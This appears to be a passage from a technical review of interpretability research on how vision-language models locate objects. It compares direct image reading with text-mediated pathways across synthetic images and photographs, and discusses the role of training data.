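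Relations do depend on the object's tokens in some way. When Liu and colleagues blocked everything after the image from attending to those tokens at all layers, relation accuracy dropped in both Qwen and LLaVA-13B. Blocking the tokens may have done more harm than replacing them because the question and answer cannot attend to a blocked token, while a replaced token can still collect information from other image tokens as it passes through the language model.

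A one-word answer about where a single object is, such as "left", needs only as much precision as a spatial relation between objects, which is less than a bounding box needs. The ablation results for boxes are therefore a poor guide to how a model produces these answers, and nobody has yet run the same ablations on them.

### Measuring what one attention head contributes

Schaumlöffel and colleagues looked for the parts of the language model that produce the box. They first blocked all tokens after the image from attending to the object, four layers at a time. Performance fell most when they did this in the early to middle layers of LLaVA and the middle to late layers of InternVL. They then examined individual attention heads with causal mediation analysis, a form of activation patching.

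They used 50 photographs and a copy of each with the object removed. They took the output of one attention head at all the prompt tokens from the model's run on the original and inserted it into the run on the copy. If the head carries information about the object, this should make the correct box more likely, even though the copy doesn't show the object.

They measure this with perplexity, which is low when the model gives the correct tokens a high probability. The researchers feed in the correct box number by number and record how probable the model finds each one, leaving out brackets and other fixed characters. The mediation fraction works like the restoration score, with perplexity in place of probability:

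$$\text{MF} = \frac{P_{\text{base}} - P_{\text{patched}}}{P_{\text{base}} - P_{\text{src}}}$$

where $P_{\text{src}}$ is the perplexity on the original photograph, $P_{\text{base}}$ on the copy, and $P_{\text{patched}}$ on the copy with the head's output inserted. If the perplexity is 3 on the original, 9 on the copy and 7.5 after the patch, the head has a mediation fraction of 1.5/6, or 0.25.

Nearly all heads scored close to zero. In LLaVA, most of the exceptions were in layers 11 to 16, and in InternVL the strongest heads were in layers 16 to 22. Switching off the highest-scoring heads reduced localization accuracy much more than switching off the same number of heads with scores near zero. Some heads, especially in InternVL, had negative scores, which means that inserting their output made the correct box less likely.

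The researchers ran the same analysis for object recognition, using the question "Is there a {class} in the image?" Of the ten most important heads for recognition, only two in LLaVA and one in InternVL were also among the ten most important for localization. Even so, switching off the recognition heads badly damaged localization. Schaumlöffel and colleagues infer that the model first identifies the object and then determines its extent. The blocking experiment fits this order, because both tasks depended on the same early layers and localization then needed further processing.

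Recognition plausibly comes before localization, since a model can't draw a box around "the dog" without working out which part of the picture is the dog. But the evidence for this order is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. The two tasks share 20 of their top 50 heads in LLaVA-7B and 18 in InternVL, so removing the recognition heads also removes many localization heads. The test also measured only localization accuracy. The case for two successive steps would be much stronger if switching off the localization heads left recognition intact.

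Liu and colleagues found a similar division between boxes and relations. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the top 50 heads for each task had only three in common, but removing the heads for boxes still lowered relation accuracy considerably, so the two tasks evidently aren't independent.

### Heads that attend to the object

Attention maps are another way to find such heads. In *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads*, Seil Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) recorded how the last text token in each of ten models attends to the image, and looked for heads whose attention is concentrated in one compact area.

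They first discarded heads that gave the image too little of their attention (less than 0.24 in LLaVA-1.5-7B). For the rest, they marked every patch with above-average attention and grouped touching patches into clusters $C_1, \dots, C_N$. The spatial entropy of the map is

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} P(C_i) \log P(C_i)$$

where $P(C_i)$ is the share of marked patches in cluster $i$. One cluster gives an entropy of 0, two equal clusters give 0.69, and scattered attention gives more. The researchers repeated this for 1,000 pairs of pictures and phrases and ranked the heads by how often they were among the ten with the lowest entropy. They call the top-ranked ones localization heads.

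Three attention heads were enough to locate an object. The researchers smoothed the heads' attention maps, added them together and drew a box around the brightest region. On the validation set of RefCOCO, a collection of photographs with phrases that each describe one object, this method scored 86.5 with LLaVA-1.5-7B, compared with 87.0 for Shikra-7B, which was built to write coordinates. The two highest-ranked heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B are both in layer 14, within the range where Schaumlöffel and colleagues later found most of the heads they identified as important.

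In this method, researchers read the box off the attention map, and the coordinates the model itself writes may differ. *ConFoThinking* (2026) describes cases in which Qwen3-VL's attention covers the right region in the middle layers but the written box is wrong, because attention drifts towards the wrong region in the late layers. Juanico's results also indicate that the model converts location into numbers in its late layers. Juanico selected the half of Qwen3-VL-4B's hidden dimensions that contributed most to the coordinate tokens and raised their strongly negative values while the model was writing. This did no harm at layers up to 24 of 36, but at layer 34 it lowered the share of objects found from 59% to about 41%.

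*Look at Where You Think* (2026) reports only a correlation between the attention of localization heads and correct answers. On questions about small details, five of these heads in Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave 22.1% of their visual attention to the relevant area when the answer was right and 11.0% when it was wrong. In another test, adding a bias towards the image at four such heads changed accuracy by no more than 0.3 points.

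Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision*, scored each attention head by how much attention it gave to the image tokens inside the true box while the model wrote its answer. Masking the top 20 heads, around 2% of the total, lowered box accuracy by up to 80 percentage points in tests on eleven models, while masking 20 random heads had little effect. The models still wrote properly formatted boxes, but in the wrong places. Masking the heads that Seil Kang and colleagues had identified lowered accuracy less.

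### Which pathway the box takes

Park and colleagues also scored heads by their attention from the question tokens to the object. Masking the heads chosen this way did less harm, and the effects were less consistent. Of the results on boxes, this is the closest to evidence about the pathway, and it favours the direct one, in which the model reads the image as it writes each number.

The experiment may have blocked both pathways, though, because a masked head presumably stops working at the question tokens as well. The score for question tokens is also an average over the whole phrase, so a head that acts only at the word "cup" would get a low score even if it mattered a great deal.

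Some attention heads could provide the text-mediated pathway. *Mechanistic Insights into Functional Sparsity in Multimodal LLMs via CoRe Heads* (Sun, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) identifies a small set, mostly in layers 13 to 24 of Qwen3-VL-4B, through which question tokens attend to the relevant part of an image. Removing these heads hurt performance on questions about long documents, but the researchers do not report testing how removal affects bounding boxes.

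The experiments of Schaumlöffel and colleagues can't separate the two pathways either. Their block stops every token after the image from attending to the object, including the question tokens, the final token and the positions where the model writes coordinates, so it cuts both pathways at their first step. Their patches cover all the prompt tokens together, so an important head in layer 14 might be writing the cup's position to the word "cup" or to the final token. Liu and colleagues used the same two designs.

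The patches change only the prompt tokens, and the copy of the photograph doesn't contain the object, so the positions that write the coordinates can't get the object's location from the image. If a patched head still makes the correct numbers more likely, some useful information must reach those positions through the prompt. But it could pass through the template markers or the final token, and part of it may be the object's identity. The researchers also supply the correct earlier numbers, which make the later ones easier to predict.

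With some changes, the paired patching that Salazar and colleagues used for one-word answers could show whether a model gets an object's position from the image or through the question's words. Researchers would run the model on a photograph with a cup at 100, 400, 300, 600 and on its mirror image, where the cup is at 700, 400, 900, 600. They would then insert the states of the question's words from the mirrored run into the original run at every layer and let the model write its box. The two true boxes don't overlap, so the output's IoU with each would show which one the model followed. A box on the right would mean that the position came from the question's words, while a box on the left would mean that it came from the image, though perhaps through the template markers.

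The first number is the easiest to interpret because the model hasn't written any others that could influence it. To measure the influence of earlier numbers, researchers could supply 700 as the left edge when the image and the question both place the cup on the left. If the model then writes 900 for the right edge, it is relying on the supplied number. Researchers could also insert an important attention head's output only at the question's words, and then only at the final token and the coordinates, to see which links that head supports.

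Mirroring might not reveal whether a model uses both pathways. A model could find the cup's general area through the question's words and then read its edges from the image tokens, because the spatial IDs in object words describe position on a four-by-four grid. Each cell is 250 units wide on Qwen3-VL's scale, and a good box needs far more exact edges. To detect this, the paired photographs would have to include small shifts of the cup, perhaps 50 units, as well as moves from one side to the other.

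## What the difference between synthetic and natural images shows

Qwen3-VL-4B answers "Where is the cup in the image?" through its question tokens when the picture is a photograph, but reads the image directly when the picture is one shape on a white background. This is an effect of distribution shift. Strictly, the term means a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives later, but researchers also use it, as here, for a difference between two test sets.

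Knowing that the data shifted from synthetic to natural images isn't enough to identify which property of the pictures matters. A product photo of a cup on a white background, for example, has a single object, like the synthetic images, but is a photograph. We can't predict which route the model will take for such a picture without knowing what makes it switch.

### What changes between the two sets

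The localization images that Salazar and colleagues used differ in at least seven ways.

| Property | Synthetic images | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | One | Usually several |
| Background | White | A real scene |
| Kind of object | Six outlined shapes, all the same size | Everyday objects of many sizes |
| Place of the object | One of four grid cells | Anywhere |
| Change within a pair | The shape moves to another cell | The whole picture flips left to right |
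| Accuracy on the full set | 100% | 55.7% |
| Presence in training data | Unlikely, since a program drew them for the study | Possible, since both photo collections are public |

Flipping the photographs is unlikely to explain the difference on its own. All six shapes (circle, square, triangle, star, diamond and pentagon) have left-right symmetry when upright, so moving one from the left cell to the right cell gives the mirror image of the original. Some of the synthetic pairs are therefore mirrored pairs, and the model's answers followed the image in those too. However, flipping a photograph also moves the background and every other object.

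Accuracy doesn't convincingly explain the difference either, because the paired test used only pairs that the model answered correctly, for both kinds of image. The 55.7% accuracy on the 1,160 Visual Genome questions also seems to depend partly on the scoring. It amounts to about 646 correct answers. But the mirrored version of that set has 768 original photographs and 768 flipped copies, and the model got 97.2% of them right, so it must have answered at least 725 of the originals correctly. If those originals all come from the full set, the two tests can't have allowed the same list of answers. Presumably the mirrored test allowed only "left" and "right". Difficulty could still matter, since a model can be more or less confident in a correct answer.

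The difference between synthetic and natural images more plausibly comes from the number of objects, the background, the kind of object, or how familiar the picture is to the model. The "center" replies on synthetic images are a less likely cause, because listing the four directions in the prompt prevents them without changing the route the model uses.

### The case for distractors

Salazar and colleagues suggest that photographs often contain distractors, meaning objects other than the one the question asks about. The model may then have to identify the right object before it can give that object's location.

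This is a good explanation in several respects. With a single circle on a white background, the model could answer "Where is the circle?" without using the word "circle", by finding the part of the picture that isn't white. In a photograph of a kitchen, it has to match "cup" to the right patches, which it can't do before it reaches that word. When the "cup" token attends to the matching patches, it can pick up their position along with everything else they contain, so searching for the cup would also produce the answer.

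Experiments that put the question before the image, so that the image tokens can attend to the question, show that models do carry out such a search. In *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*, Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026) gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B questions such as "What shapes are above the green square?" followed by pictures of three shapes. They trained linear probes on each shape's image tokens to predict which shape the question was about. The probes performed at chance in the early layers but much better in the middle and late layers. When the prompt was empty or only described the shapes, they performed at chance in every layer.

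The researchers then averaged the difference between a shape's states when the question referred to it and when it didn't. Adding or subtracting this vector reversed about 60% of the model's correct answers to counting questions and nearly all of its correct answers on the other two tasks. Vectors calculated from synthetic pictures also reversed answers on 100 COCO photographs. Marking the relevant object therefore seems to be a separate step that works similarly on both kinds of image. When the image comes first, as it did for Salazar and colleagues, the marking has to happen at a later position, and the object's name is an obvious candidate. It could also happen at the final token, where the model can read "cup" and then search the image.

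The knockout results also fit the distractor explanation. Blocking the final token from reading the image made Qwen3-VL-4B slightly more accurate on photographs, as one would expect if that token sometimes picks up the positions of the wrong objects.

However, the noise-image test showed that the question tokens hold a copy of the shape's position even when the shape is alone on a white background, so the position can reach the question's words without distractors. An explanation based on distractors would have to account for why the final token uses that copy on photographs but not on synthetic images.

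One possible answer is that the two sources compete. The final token gets a single clear position from an image with one object, but many positions from an image with several. In the second case, the copy at "cup" is the only position already tied to the name. This claim is narrower than the claim that the model has to find the object first, and Salazar and colleagues didn't test it. They could test it by counting the objects in their existing photographs. If it is right, the roughly 180 of 1,770 photograph pairs that produced answers following the image should contain fewer objects than the rest.

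Recognition in photographs also looks like a counterexample to the distractor explanation. To answer "What is the person holding?", a model has to find the person and then the object in their hands, often in a crowded scene, yet the answers almost always followed the image. The explanation could still hold if the search gives the model only the object's location, so that it has to go back to the image tokens to name the object. Assouel and colleagues found a sequence like this when their model named the colour of a shape.

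The patching test can't rule this out because it compared the probabilities of just two names, one for the object in each photograph. If the inserted states directed the final token to the wrong part of the original photograph, the model would still be unlikely to name an object that appears only in the other photograph.

### Visual complexity and unfamiliarity

Salazar and colleagues also mention visual complexity but don't separate it from distractors. Whether the two are different depends on how one measures complexity. *Seeing Beyond Redundancy* (2026) grades scenes by the number of objects (up to two, three to five, or more than five), which makes complexity almost the same thing as distractors. *Focusing by Contrastive Attention* (2025) instead uses the density of edges and the variety of colours. By this measure, a lone cat on a patterned carpet is a complex scene even though it has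 few objects.

A busy background could plausibly weaken the direct pathway even without competing objects, because the final token would have to pick out the cat's patches from many detailed ones. *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (Du, Nian and colleagues, 2026) provides some indirect evidence that making a picture harder to read can change which source a model relies on. The paper studies models that, like Qwen3-VL, receive image features at the language model's input and again at deeper layers.

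The researchers gave the two entry points conflicting versions of the same picture. In one test, the picture showed two striped shapes, and the versions differed only in the direction of the stripes on one shape. The deeper features switched 20% of Qwen3-VL-32B's answers about that shape when the input picture was sharp and 81% when it was mildly blurred. When the two versions agreed, the model answered every question correctly, with or without the blur.

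The scene, the question and the number of objects stayed the same, so poorer image quality was enough to shift the balance. The shift did not show up in accuracy. Both sets of features enter at the image tokens, so the experiment does not directly test the text-mediated pathway, but it weakens the assumption that distractors must be responsible.

Unfamiliarity could also explain the difference, and it depends on the training data as well as the picture. A model may have learned to locate objects in ordinary photographs through the question's words, but use a simpler method for pictures unlike those photographs. However, LLaVA-1.5-7B uses text mediation even for a single shape on a white background, so neither an unusual picture nor a lack of distractors makes every model use the direct pathway.

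### What the existing results rule out

Questions about the relation between two objects are the most useful control. Qwen3-VL-4B answered them through the question tokens even when the picture showed two plain shapes on a white background, so the text-mediated pathway doesn't require a photograph or a background scene.

These pictures differ from the localization ones only by an extra shape in the centre, but the question also changed to "Where is the star in relation to the circle?", which requires a comparison. Either the extra shape or the comparison might explain why the model relies on the question tokens here. Researchers could test this by showing the two-shape pictures and asking "Where is the star in the image?" The extra shape would be the cause if the answers still depended on the question tokens, and the comparison would be the cause if they depended directly on the image.

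The result for relations doesn't show that realism is irrelevant to localization, either. Suppose the question and the picture can both make the task harder, and the model switches to text mediation above a certain level of difficulty. Naming an object might stay below that level for any picture, and comparing two objects might always exceed it. The kind of picture would then matter only for localization, which lies in between. This explanation fits the results for all three tasks, whichever property of photographs makes them harder.

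The knockouts on relation questions give a rough way to look for such a gradient. The table shows the accuracy a model loses when its question tokens can't read the image, divided by the accuracy it gains from the real image instead of a black one.

| Images of two objects | Qwen3-VL-4B | InternVL3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain shapes on white | 14% | 52% |
| Staged scenes (two sets) | 54–59% | 33–37% |
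| Everyday photographs (three sets) | 46–77% | 55–62% |

For Qwen3-VL-4B, the link from image to question matters much more on photographs than on plain shapes, but not consistently more on everyday scenes than on staged ones. InternVL3.5-4B depends on the link less for staged scenes than for plain shapes. So the two models show no common trend as images become more realistic or cluttered. The image sets also have different lists of answers, which makes them harder to compare.

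Kang and colleagues extracted their spatial IDs from computer-rendered objects on real backgrounds, so the record at the object words doesn't depend on the objects coming from a real photograph. But each of these images contained two objects, so the study can't separate the effect of having two objects from the effect of having a background. In one further example, with two objects on a blank background, swapping the states of the object words still shifted the answer. That example adds little to the result for plain shapes because it is a single picture and the question was about a relation.

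Cui and colleagues came closest to testing the effect of the background alone. They put 15 real backgrounds behind the squares, shapes and objects they had previously shown on white, and repeated their experiments on two models. The strips of position information remained, and patching the squares without the strips still didn't reliably change the answer. Real backgrounds evidently don't disrupt the way these models encode position or use it to find a colour. However, the pictures always contained three objects, and they patched only image tokens, so their results can't show whether a background makes the final token rely more on the question's words.

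The number of objects may also affect which pathway a model uses. *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that adding one visual distractor raised the share of a model's attention on the image from 0.96% to 2.04%, while going from one distractor to four made no further difference. If the choice of pathway works the same way, going from one object to two should matter most. This evidence is weak because the models were writing out their reasoning, and the share of attention on the image doesn't show which pathway they used.

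### Do findings from synthetic images hold on photographs?

Internal codes that researchers extract from synthetic images often work on photographs too. Song and colleagues' vectors for the relevant object worked on photographs, as did the position vectors Kang and colleagues calculated from rendered objects.

To test transfer between two sets of photographs, Cui and colleagues trained one position probe on staged photographs and another on everyday COCO photographs, then used each to strengthen the position signal in Qwen2-VL-2B. On left-right questions about COCO photographs, the staged probe corrected 48.1% of the model's errors and the COCO probe 47.2%. The COCO probe transferred less well. On the staged photographs, it corrected 32.4% of errors, compared with 43.2% for the staged probe.

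The evidence for transfer from synthetic images is less clear. According to the main text, probes trained on synthetic images of objects also reveal the strips in staged photographs, but the appendix describes training the probes on objects in those photographs. If both passages describe the same experiment, that experiment shows that the strips exist in photographs but not that a probe trained on synthetic images can find them.

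The balance between the two sources seems to transfer less well from synthetic to natural images than the codes do. Du and colleagues tested four models on both kinds of image. On synthetic pictures, fading the colours at the input increased the influence of the deeper features on the scores for the two possible colours in all four models. On photographs, reducing the contrast at the input had this effect in the two Qwen models, but the result was uncertain in a third model and reversed in the fourth. Even in Qwen3-VL-32B, the share of answers hardly changed.

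The localization results follow a similar pattern, since the copy of the object's position in the question tokens determines the answer only when the image is a photograph. Synthetic images therefore seem more reliable for finding what information a model stores than for finding which copy of it the model uses.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

*Can Vision-Language Models Count?* (2025) varies one property of an image at a time, starting from black circles on a white background. It changes the shape, colour or texture of the objects, or the colour or texture of the background, while keeping every object in place and tracking the model's attention. The same approach could work for studying the two pathways if combined with paired patching.

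A crossed experiment would use four sets of pictures, showing either one object or several on either a white or a real background. The objects would be cut-outs of everyday things, such as cups and shoes, so that the same cup could appear in all four sets. The pictures would come in pairs that differed only in whether the cup was on the left or the right, which avoids flipping whole photographs. The other objects would appear equally often on both sides, so that their positions gave no clue to the answer. The question would always be "Where is the cup in the image?"

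Researchers would then patch the question tokens and record how often the answer followed them. Let $s_{nb}$ be that share, with $n$ as 1 or "many" for the number of objects and $b$ as "white" or "real" for the background. The average effect of adding distractors is

$$D = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(s_{\text{many, white}} - s_{1,\text{white}}) + (s_{\text{many, real}} - s_{1,\text{real}})\right]$$

and the average effect of a real background is

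$$B = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(s_{1,\text{real}} - s_{1,\text{white}}) + (s_{\text{many, real}} - s_{\text{many, white}})\right]$$

For example, suppose the share for one object is 0% on a white background and 5% on a real one, and the shares for several objects are 85% and 90%. Then $D$ would be 85 percentage points and $B$ would be 5, so distractors would account for nearly all of the change. With 200 pairs in each set, the margin of error on a share would be at most about 7 points, which is small enough to detect an effect as large as the one Salazar and colleagues found.

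The table gives the source that the answers should mostly follow under each explanation.

| Explanation | One object, white | One object, real | Several, white | Several, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distractors | Image | Image | Question | Question |
| Busy background | Image | Question | Image | Question |
| Unfamiliar white background | Image | Question | Image | Question |
| Combined difficulty | Image | Mixed | Mixed | Question |
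| Flipping the whole photograph | Image | Image | Image | Image |
| Everyday objects instead of shapes | Question | Question | Question | Question |

The results may differ because natural backgrounds are busier or because the white synthetic background is unfamiliar. Both explanations make the same predictions for these images, so separating them would take two more sets of single-object images. One would show the cup against a bare wall, which is plain but ordinary. The other would show it against a dense computer-generated pattern, which is busy but unusual. The answers should follow the question tokens only with the pattern if busyness matters, and only with the wall if familiarity matters.

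The researchers would also need to patch the template markers separately, to rule out a route through them. Pasted objects can also look out of place, which might affect the model. Du and colleagues avoided this by recolouring single objects in real photographs, but moving an object is harder because it leaves a gap to fill. A smaller set of carefully edited photographs would at least show whether the results from the pasted pictures hold for more natural ones.

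## What training data may contribute

Salazar and colleagues studied only finished models and did not test how the two pathways arise during training. Training data is an obvious possible cause, since a model may process familiar pictures differently from unfamiliar ones. But none of the studies described here varied a model's training data and then tested which pathway it used to locate an object.

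The indirect evidence bears on two claims that are easy to confuse. The first, that training data changes how accurately a model locates objects, is well supported. The second is that training data changes the route by which an object's position reaches the answer. Accuracy is weak evidence about the route, since Qwen3-VL-4B answers every synthetic question correctly but uses different pathways for different tasks.

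### The exception among the three model families

Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 localize objects through the direct pathway on synthetic images and through text mediation on photographs, but LLaVA-1.5-7B uses text mediation on both. Its layer-by-layer restoration scores are evidence for this, as are the knockouts, in which blocking either leg of the text-mediated pathway badly hurts its accuracy on synthetic images. Salazar and colleagues report the share of answers that follow the question tokens only for the Qwen3-VL models, so LLaVA's share can't be compared with Qwen3-VL-4B's 0%.

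LLaVA-1.5's training was fairly simple. *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction* (Palacios, Basile and colleagues, 2026) describes its two stages. In the first, developers trained only the adapter between the image encoder and the language model. In the second, called visual instruction tuning, they also trained the language model, using 665,000 examples of instructions and answers. Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 are about two years newer and learned from far more data.

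The newer models may have trained more on simple localization and learned a shortcut for it. The presence of box annotations in the training data can't by itself explain the difference, because all three families write bounding boxes on request and so must have learned from some. The number of boxes could still matter, as could synthetic pictures in the training mixture.

The comparison can't settle this because the models differ in too many other ways. LLaVA-1.5 builds on Vicuna, while InternVL3.5-4B and Qwen3-VL-4B both build on language models from the Qwen3 series. The behaviour that InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL share could therefore come from text-only training, before either model received any images. The encoders, image resolution and training stages also differ. Qwen3-VL adds encoder features in the language model's early layers, but this is unlikely to be why it switches routes, since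 InternVL3.5 doesn't add them and switches too.

Difficulty is another possible explanation. LLaVA-1.5-7B misplaces about a quarter of the synthetic shapes, while the other two models locate all of them. If models use text mediation when a question is hard for them, a lone shape may be hard enough for LLaVA to trigger it. Training data would then affect the route only by making the task easier. On the flipped photographs, all three models use the same route, and the accuracy gap is smaller. LLaVA-1.5-7B scores 87% to 88%, InternVL3.5-4B 90% to 91% and Qwen3-VL-4B 95% to 97%.

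The comparison is also less informative for relations because LLaVA does poorly on them. On synthetic images, it answers 28.5% of relation questions correctly, compared with 24.8% when given a black image, so few pairs were usable for patching.

### What multimodal training changes inside the language model

Comparing one model before and after a stage of training removes most of these differences. Palacios and colleagues did this with pairs of prompts that contained the same information. One prompt had a picture and a question, and the other had a caption in place of the picture. They recorded the final token's hidden state for each of $N$ such pairs. For each picture prompt, they found the picture prompt with the most similar state and looked up how the two corresponding caption prompts ranked as neighbours. If that rank is $r_i$, the mismatch is

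$$\Delta = \frac{2}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i$$

A value near 0 means pictures and captions produce the same neighbours, and a value near 1 means the two arrangements are unrelated. After instruction tuning, pictures and captions matched strongly in the middle layers (6 to 13 in LLaVA-1.5-7B, 8 to 13 in InternVL2-8B and roughly 16 to 22 in LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-4B).

The researchers also repeated the second training stage while updating only some layers. Training only layers 6 to 16 of LLaVA-1.5-7B gave 98.9% of the performance of full training. Training all the other layers gave 93.7%, though there were about twice as many of them. The difference was smaller in LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-4B, with 100.4% for layers 8 to 25 and 98.0% for the rest.

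Instruction tuning seems to help most in a plausible part of LLaVA, since other experiments found object positions at the question's words in much the same part. But the comparison of hidden states can't show whether the final token read the picture directly or through the question, because its state could come to resemble the caption version either way. Palacios and colleagues also ran knockouts, but these blocked every text token from reading the image, which cuts both pathways at once.

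Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning*, studied the text positions in LLaVA-MORE, which joins a CLIP encoder to Llama 3.1 8B. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a hidden state as a short list of active features, each with its own direction. They started with autoencoders trained on the language model alone and continued training them on LLaVA-MORE's hidden states at text positions, using 50,000 image-question pairs.

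They looked for features that responded to visual input and whose directions had rotated more than most. About 5% of features met both conditions. Among these, they looked for features that became active more often when the question contained a word such as "left" or "behind", and filtered out those that responded only to the wording. Using a fast approximation of activation patching, they traced the remaining features to a few attention heads in the middle layers.

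This is roughly what one would expect if multimodal training built the first step of the text-mediated pathway, in which a few heads carry spatial information to the question's words. But the original autoencoders had learned from the language model without images, so some of the rotation may reflect the switch to short questions about pictures rather than a change in the model. Naghashyar and colleagues report that ablation studies show that these features are involved in the model's spatial reasoning. However, ablation doesn't show how much of the information about an object's position reaches the answer through these features and how much the final token reads directly from the image.

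### Training on positions

Rizzoli, Alghisi and colleagues (2025) give the clearest evidence that training data changes accuracy. In *Synthetic Stimuli, Real Gains*, they asked models to choose which of nine listed regions of an image contained an object. Their synthetic images each showed one coloured shape on a black background. They balanced 1,296 training examples across positions and tested on combinations of colour and shape that the training set lacked. For comparison, they trained the same models on about 161,000 questions about COCO photographs, and separately on about 1,300 COCO questions balanced by position and object category. The table gives percentage accuracy on COCO test photographs.

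| Model | Before training | Synthetic, 1,300 | COCO, 161,000 | Balanced COCO, 1,300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 30 | 43 | 0 | 67 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 8B | 45 | 65 | 26 | 64 |
| Molmo 7B | 37 | 58 | 6 | 45 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 39 | 60 | 20 | 61 |

Training on a small set of images of shapes on a black background made all of these models better at locating objects in photographs. On the synthetic test images, it raised accuracy from between 42% and 67% to at least 96%, and about 130 examples produced most of that gain.

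The paper emphasises that synthetic training beat training on the full COCO set, but the COCO training did so much damage that it is a poor benchmark. Two of the models fell below the 11% expected from guessing, presumably because they had stopped answering properly. The balanced photographs are a fairer comparison. They helped LLaVA-NeXT much more than the synthetic shapes did, helped Molmo less, and made almost no difference either way for the other two models. Balance seems to matter more than whether the images are synthetic.

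These results don't show how training improves a model's accuracy on photographs. Its question tokens could hold more accurate positions, its final token could read the image better, or it could have learned to choose among nine region names. Qwen2-VL reached nearly the same accuracy on photographs after training on either small set, but it may have improved in a different way with each.

Kang and colleagues more deliberately trained a model to store correct positions at the question's words. They used a Qwen2 vision-language model with 2 billion parameters and synthetic pictures of objects on natural backgrounds. In one version, they added a penalty at layer 11 to the usual penalty for wrong answers. The added penalty applied whenever the spatial ID at the object's word pointed away from the correct one.

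On spatial-relation questions about COCO photographs, accuracy rose from 77% to 91% after 3,200 training steps with the extra penalty and to 85% without it. The synthetic pictures alone therefore accounted for 8 of the 14 percentage points gained. The two versions were equally accurate at 800 steps and diverged only later, when the ordinary penalty had fallen almost to zero and could contribute little more to training.

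Kang and colleagues trained only parts of the last six blocks of the image encoder and left the language model's weights unchanged. The attention heads that carry positions to the object words therefore did not change, so the improvement had to come from better information in the image tokens, which could help either pathway. The extra penalty favors correct positions at the object words, so it is unlikely to have weakened text mediation, but they report no patching test on the trained model that would measure the change. They also tested relations, which are text-mediated in Qwen3-VL anyway.

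### Reinforcement learning and attention to the image

In reinforcement learning, a model tries actions and is rewarded for success, without being given correct answers to copy. In *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) used this method to train Qwen2.5-VL-3B in four simulated environments, including a grid of ice with holes to avoid and a box-pushing puzzle. Over 150 training steps, the model's success rate on the ice grid rose from 16% to 78%. At the start and at ten later checkpoints, the researchers also asked the model separate questions about still images, such as how many holes a map contained. Its accuracy on these questions rose by up to about 11 percentage points.

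They trained probes at each checkpoint to see where the improvement came from. For the ice maps, a probe on the image encoder's output stayed between 66% and 69%, while a probe on layer 17 of the language model climbed from 81% to 92%. The box puzzle showed the same pattern. The encoder probe stayed between 21% and 24%, and the layer 17 probe rose from 48% to a high of 64%. The language model made better use of the encoder's output, which held about as much readable information as before.

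Attention to the image also grew slightly. The average attention that an image token received, divided by the average for all tokens, rose from 0.340 to 0.358, about 5%, while the same ratio for text tokens fell from 2.70 to 2.66. To test whether more attention to the image could help by itself, the researchers took the model from before the training and added a constant to the attention scores of all image tokens in the second half of its layers. Accuracy rose from 28.9% to 33.9% on the ice maps and by 1.1 to 2.9 points in the other three environments. The ice-map percentages are consistent with a test set of 180 images, in which case the model answered nine more correctly.

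Even a large gain would not have shown which pathway the model uses, because the added constant affects attention to the image from both the question tokens and the final token. It therefore strengthens both the direct pathway and the first step of the text-mediated pathway. The attention ratios don't distinguish the two pathways either. The questions were about counts and identities, never about the location of a named object.

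The study shows that the training method matters as well as the pictures. When Zhang, Liao and colleagues trained the same model to imitate 2,400 expert action sequences per environment, it didn't get better at the questions about still images. Two model families could therefore differ because of how their developers used the data, even if the data were identical.

*Self-Rewarding Vision-Language Model via Reasoning Decomposition* (2025) reports a less uniform change after further training, with attention to image tokens rising in layers 0 to 7 and 14 to 27 but falling in layers 8 to 13. The fall would be interesting if it occurred at the question's words, because text mediation depends on those words taking in information from the image in the middle layers. The published averages don't show which tokens attended less. The paper's measurement is also unclear, because it describes the changes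 as L2 distances, which can't be negative and so can't show a fall.

### A case where training changed the route

*Seeing to Generalize* (Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues, 2026) found that further training changed which links a transformer relied on, though the task was not locating objects. The researchers trained a small 12-layer model on a retrieval puzzle. A prompt might list a red circle and a green triangle, assign item A to the circle and item B to the triangle, and then ask for the red item. The answer is A, and finding it requires linking red to the circle and the circle to A.

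The model first learned the puzzle from text, with up to eight objects per prompt. When the researchers gave it longer lists, its accuracy was only 37.2%. They then trained it on versions that replaced the first list with pictures of the coloured shapes, and afterwards on a mixture of pictures and text. Its accuracy on the longer text lists rose to 69.5%.

To find out what had changed, they swapped hidden states between prompts designed so that two possible methods would give different answers. The text-trained model relied mostly on order. It stored the fact that red appeared in the first pair, separately stored the fact that item A belonged to the shape in the first pair, and matched the two pair numbers. After training on pictures, it matched content. The token for "circle" took on the colour red from its neighbour, and the model then searched for the item linked to something red. The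 model probably stopped relying on order because a shape can appear anywhere in a picture, so counting pairs doesn't help locate it.

Knockouts, which block individual links within a model, showed the change. In one text-trained model, blocking information from the matching colour in the list to the question's colour word cut accuracy by 84 percentage points. The same block in an image-trained model lowered it by 12 points. Blocking information from a listed shape's colour to the shape itself had no effect in the text-trained model but cut accuracy by 88 points in the image-trained one. Both models solved the puzzle from text within the trained length, but they used different connections to do so.

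Image training may not fully explain the model's shift to the new method. Before the image stage, Buzeta and colleagues trained the model with meaningless tokens between the pairs, and on a text exercise in naming the shape that went with a colour. The meaningless tokens alone raised accuracy on long lists to 57.5%, but the model still worked mainly by order. The naming exercise is a more likely explanation, because it practises the same link between colour and shape that the new method uses. The paper's main comparison doesn't include a model that did this exercise without also training on images.

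For larger models, the only evidence comes from comparing released versions. Qwen3-VL-8B relied on content more than the text-only Qwen3-8B did, with a content-to-order ratio of 2.46 compared with 1.82. In the two previous generations, the ratios differed by only 0.12 and 0.06.

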